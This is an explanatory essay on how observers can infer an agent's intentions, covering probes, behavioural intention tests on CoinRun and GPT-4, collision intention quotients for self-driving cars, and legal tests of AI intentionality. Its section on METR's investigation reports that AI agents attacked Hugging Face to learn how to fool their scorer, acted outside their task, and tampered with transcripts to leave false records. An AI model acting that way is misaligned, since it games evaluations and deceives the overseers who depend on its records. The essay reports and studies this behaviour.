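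This is more direct evidence than any score on the questions, but the probe may partly have learned to detect blame, since people who acted deliberately in stories that end badly usually deserve more of it. Pushing in that direction could then produce a harsher label without changing how the model represents the agent's mind. Random directions don't rule this out, because they have no connection with blame either. In the main experiments, the researchers also changed the activity only after the models had finished writing their reasoning, so the change could affect the label but not the reasoning that was supposed to support it.

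Stories with good outcomes would help distinguish the two explanations. If the direction represents acting deliberately, pushing the model towards it should make the model give more credit to an agent who helps someone, whereas if it represents blame, the same push should make the model judge the helper more harshly. Researchers could also apply the push while the model is still reading the story, then ask what the agent was trying to do before asking for a verdict. If the model bases its verdict on an inferred intention, both answers should change together.

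## When the agent being judged is a machine

Thomson's test for the loop case is to suppose that the man on the track vanished just before the bystander touched the switch. With a human bystander, an observer can only imagine what would happen next. If a program controls the switch, the observer can load it into a simulator, delete the man and see what the program does. The observer can also run the scene a thousand times and count how often the program throws the switch, which gives its choice probabilities without assuming anything about β.

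Rerunning a program to infer its intentions requires access to the program and a realistic simulator. A program that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, and reruns cannot distinguish odd desires from poor planning if both lead to the same choices. But reruns can rule out many explanations that a single recorded act cannot.

### Guaranteeing the outcome and running the agent again

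The main definition of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2024 depends on the agent's own model of the world, which is hard to extract from a neural network. They therefore added a behavioural version. The observer records what the agent does, changes the situation so that a particular outcome will happen anyway, and runs the agent again. If guaranteeing the outcome changes what the agent does, the agent intended it:

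policy in the original situation ≠ policy when the outcome is guaranteed

As before, the observer looks for the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances that makes the difference. The observer doesn't need to know what the agent values to apply this test.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy in every altered version of the situation and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. The second condition matters because some programs choose at random between equally good options. A delivery robot might go left on one run, then right on the next after the observer guarantees that a certain door will be open, even though the door didn't affect its choice. For such a program, the observer has to compare how often it takes each route over many runs.

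Their first demonstration uses other researchers' results from CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and collect a coin. One program trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another trained with coins in many different places. On the first kind of level, both programs would run to the right and finish with the coin. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of the character, the first program kept heading for the end of the level, so under the behavioural definition it had not intended to get the coin. The second program changed course, so under the same definition it had intended to get the coin.

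Ward and colleagues' result shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first program's action. The program might still have intended to get the coin together with something else, as the charity donor wanted several benefits at once. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that testing every combination of outcomes is infeasible.

They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023:

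| GPT-4's task and first response | What the researchers changed | GPT-4's new response |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat | The user added that an ambulance was on the way | It advised chewing an aspirin, barring an allergy |
| Told to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit | The user said "banana" | It stopped hinting |
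| The same task | The user said "apple" | It kept hinting at a banana |
| Asked to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it did so | The user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it | It refused |

According to the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help and to say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then moved on to bananas, as an agent pursuing a means to an end would.

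The last row is awkward because the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with an explosive until the user named it. In that case, it would resemble the nephew who runs over a pedestrian without realising the man is his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, and seeing the explosive named may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

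In both explanations, the added sentence does more than guarantee the outcome. A further test could have the user name the explosive but claim not to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, it would be reacting to the name, and the refusal wouldn't show whether GPT-4 meant to teach anyone. The "apple" version is a similar control, showing that GPT-4 doesn't leave out its hints whenever the user mentions a fruit. Ward and colleagues show only one exchange for each version, so these exchanges demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about GPT-4.

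### Comparing the agent with the best and worst it could have done

After a self-driving car hits someone, an investigator may want to know whether it did so intentionally. In some older AI systems, programmers wrote the intentions into the code, where anyone could read them, but a system that learned from experience has no intentions written down. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes assessing intention by comparing what the car did with everything else it could have done.

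They model the street as a Markov decision problem, as in the maze studies. At each moment, a program calculates three probabilities of a collision: the highest that any driving policy could produce (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the one that the car's actual policy produces (P_car). These give two measures:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the driver could affect the outcome. The quotient is 1 if the car drives as a perfect assassin would and 0 if it drives as safely as possible. The investigator averages agency over the whole drive, and averages the quotient with more weight on moments of high agency. Here is an invented drive with two moments:

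| Moment | P_min | P_max | P_car | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching on a dry road | 10% | 80% | 66% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Already skidding | 85% | 95% | 87% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Average agency is 0.40. The weighted quotient is (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.73, compared with a plain average of 0.50. The car's behaviour during the skid hardly counts because it could do little about the collision by then.

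Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence that the car intended the collision, and 0.25 or less as evidence that it didn't. If the quotient falls between these values, or average agency is below 0.5, they consider the evidence insufficient.

In their example, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing where a parked truck blocks the view and the road is slippery. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since nobody expects a car to drive like that. For the recorded drive, the quotient is 0.73 and agency is only 0.18. The safest driver would have had nearly the same chance of a collision as the most dangerous one, so the investigator can't reach a conclusion.

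Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. They added five variations at a time and recalculated. With 20 variations plus the original drive, the average quotient was 0.84 and agency had reached 0.50, just enough for a finding that the car intended the collision.

They then compared this car with two others. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work, explains how each was designed:

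| The car's design | Drives analysed | Quotient | Agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intended |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intended |

The findings fit the designs, but the test was easy because Cano Córdoba built the first car and the recorded drive by hand to illustrate the method. Cano Córdoba also calls the thresholds arbitrary and leaves a comparison with human judgments to later work. Both publications define a collision as the car and pedestrian being within five metres of each other along the street *or* across it. That would count a car at the far end of the road as having hit the pedestrian, so the "or" is presumably a misprint for "and".

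"Not enough evidence" is also a poor description of the second car. After 100 drives with plenty of agency, its quotient had settled near 0.53, which is good evidence that the car was neither trying to hit the pedestrian nor trying to avoid him. According to the thesis, recklessness appears as a middle-range quotient. A fourth finding, "reckless", would let an investigator distinguish this car from one that never had much control.

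The stopping rule may also cause trouble. The investigator keeps adding variations until the figures cross a threshold or reach a limit. A car whose true quotient is just below 0.75 gets many chances to cross the threshold by luck, and the investigation ends the first time it does. Fixing the number of variations in advance would avoid this.

Cano Córdoba admits that the method leaves out the agent's beliefs. He imagines a car whose camera misreads a speed limit of 30 as 80. The car speeds up in every 30 zone, so the method gives evidence of intentional speeding, although the car is trying to obey the limit. He argues that for other road users, this systematic fault is equivalent to speeding on purpose. That is fair if the aim is to get the car off the road. But an investigator who wants to know what the car was trying to do can run it again with the correct limit sent by radio, and if it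 slows down, conclude that it wasn't trying to speed.

A more serious problem for applying double effect is that the quotient doesn't separate intended outcomes from side effects. Throwing the switch makes the death of the man on the side track certain, and leaving it alone prevents his death. A program that throws it to save the five therefore has an agency of 1 and a quotient of 1 for the death, the same as a program whose goal is his death. Varying the scene so nobody is on the main track helps, because the first program then leaves the switch alone and its average quotient falls to 0.5.

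The same variation also gives 0.5 on the loop, so it can't distinguish the two tracks. Ward and colleagues' test does distinguish them, at least if the trolley counts as one threat, because guaranteeing the hit makes throwing the switch on the loop unnecessary. But when the hit is guaranteed, P_max and P_min are equal and agency is 0, so the weighted average gives no weight to the run that would show whether the hit was a means.

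### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

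According to METR, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work. The agents were looking for a way to fool it. Someone who knew only that they were taking a test might guess that they wanted the answers, but legitimate solutions were of little use to them. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and many were already confident of this.

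The agents also assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included that check. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents assumed, would find their plan hard to understand.

The evidence came from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. Agents that joined the attack recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. METR reports that they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. An agent's reason for joining could therefore differ from the purpose of the attack.

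METR's "seemed" and "primarily" are appropriate. The records lacked a small part of the activity, and there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI models to read it, though they describe those models as often unreliable. The agents had tampered with about 7 percent of the transcripts, leaving false records of actions. All the tampering METR noticed was small in scale, but more thorough tampering would have been harder to notice. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, which is some reason to trust it more than the record of their actions. A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its behaviour, so it also helps that the messages, reasoning and actions broadly pointed to the same motive.

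A stronger test would have been to rerun the agents with a full description of the scorer from the start and see whether they still attacked. But METR had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation.

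### Reading too much into a machine

Some researchers think words like "motivated" are inappropriate for machines. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warned in 2022 against anthropomorphising AI systems by using terms such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". People use these words for one another against a background of shared human life, and a reader may assume that an AI system described in the same words shares that background.

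Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to how researchers gather evidence of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily and relied too much on anecdotes, and research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

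Ward and colleagues think they can avoid the first objection by defining intention in terms of behaviour that observers can test. By their definition, saying that GPT-4 intends the user to say "banana" means predicting that it will stop hinting once the user has said it. Anyone can check that prediction without deciding whether GPT-4 has inner experience. Someone who dislikes the word "intends" can use another word for the same pattern of behaviour.

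This reply makes the definition cover a great many systems. If a wood stove keeps a room at 20 degrees, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so by this test it normally intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this breadth, and say the definition is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Further tests can show how close the resemblance is. A candle next to the thermostat will keep the heating off while the rest of the room stays cold, whereas an agent pursuing a warm room would find a way to heat it despite the candle.

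The behavioural definition alone doesn't answer the objection from Summerfield and colleagues, because someone can still apply it to a handful of striking examples. The exchanges with GPT-4 are close to anecdotes. METR had far more data, but it explained the motive without a comparison group, such as similar agents given solvable tasks. Repeated runs with controls would answer the objection better than more careful wording.

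Even strong evidence of a machine's behavioural intentions would not show that it deserves blame. Under the doctrine of double effect, an observer needs to know what part the harm played in the agent's plan, and behaviour can be evidence of that. But blame in the ordinary sense also assumes that the agent can answer for what it did, and experiments with coins or bananas provide no evidence about whether a program can.

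### Measuring intent or judging by risk

Courts need someone to hold responsible whether or not machines deserve blame. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes a gap in the law when an AI system that plans over long periods causes harm that no person chose or foresaw. The developer may lack the state of mind that the law requires, the user may have been too far removed from the decision, and the system can't bear legal duties.

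Their proposal, the Functional Intentionality Test, scores a system from 0 to 4 on five features of its behaviour:

- purpose: it pursues a stable objective
- foresight: it anticipates consequences
- volition: it starts actions that nobody asked for
- temporal commitment: it keeps to a plan over time and despite interruptions
- coherence: its steps and explanations fit together

The average score places a system at one of five levels, from 0 to 4, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. For example, Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts contracts, revises clauses without being told to and keeps working towards the client's aims. They give it about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and suggest a lawyer approve its important clauses. Developers could lower a system's level by limiting its memory, the length of its plans or the number of tools it has.

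Nobody has yet validated this proposal, and Chiappetta and Mahari warn that a system might behave differently during the evaluation. The average can also hide the most important difference between systems. A system that scores 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else gets 3.2, and so does one that scores 4 for foresight and 3 for everything else. Both are at level 3, but only the second is likely to foresee a harm. Chiappetta and Mahari do suggest different restrictions for different profiles, so a regulator should look at the five scores separately.

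The test estimates how far a system pursues goals in general, while the trolley cases concern what someone intended by a particular action. An investigator at the crossing wants to know whether the car meant to hit this pedestrian, and a car could score 4 on every feature and still hit someone by accident.

The law could instead ignore the machine's intentions and judge the risk it creates. Chiappetta and Mahari cite a 2024 article by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin whose title describes AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". A court could then ask whether the people who built or used a system exposed others to more danger than they should have.

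For each of the three cars, multiplying agency by the quotient gives roughly how much its policy raised the chance of a collision above the lowest possible. This is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness, except that it leaves out what would be lost by driving more safely. The increase is about 45 percentage points for the car that hits pedestrians when it can, 34 for the car that ignores them and 7 for the cautious one. The method based on intention reached no finding about the car that ignores pedestrians, but a court that judged by risk would have strong grounds to find against its maker.

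Risk alone is less useful for deciding how to prevent the next collision. Suppose the city bans parking near crossings to give cars a clear view. The cautious car should become safer, and the car that ignores pedestrians will drive much as before. The car that hits pedestrians when it can may become more dangerous, because it will see them sooner.
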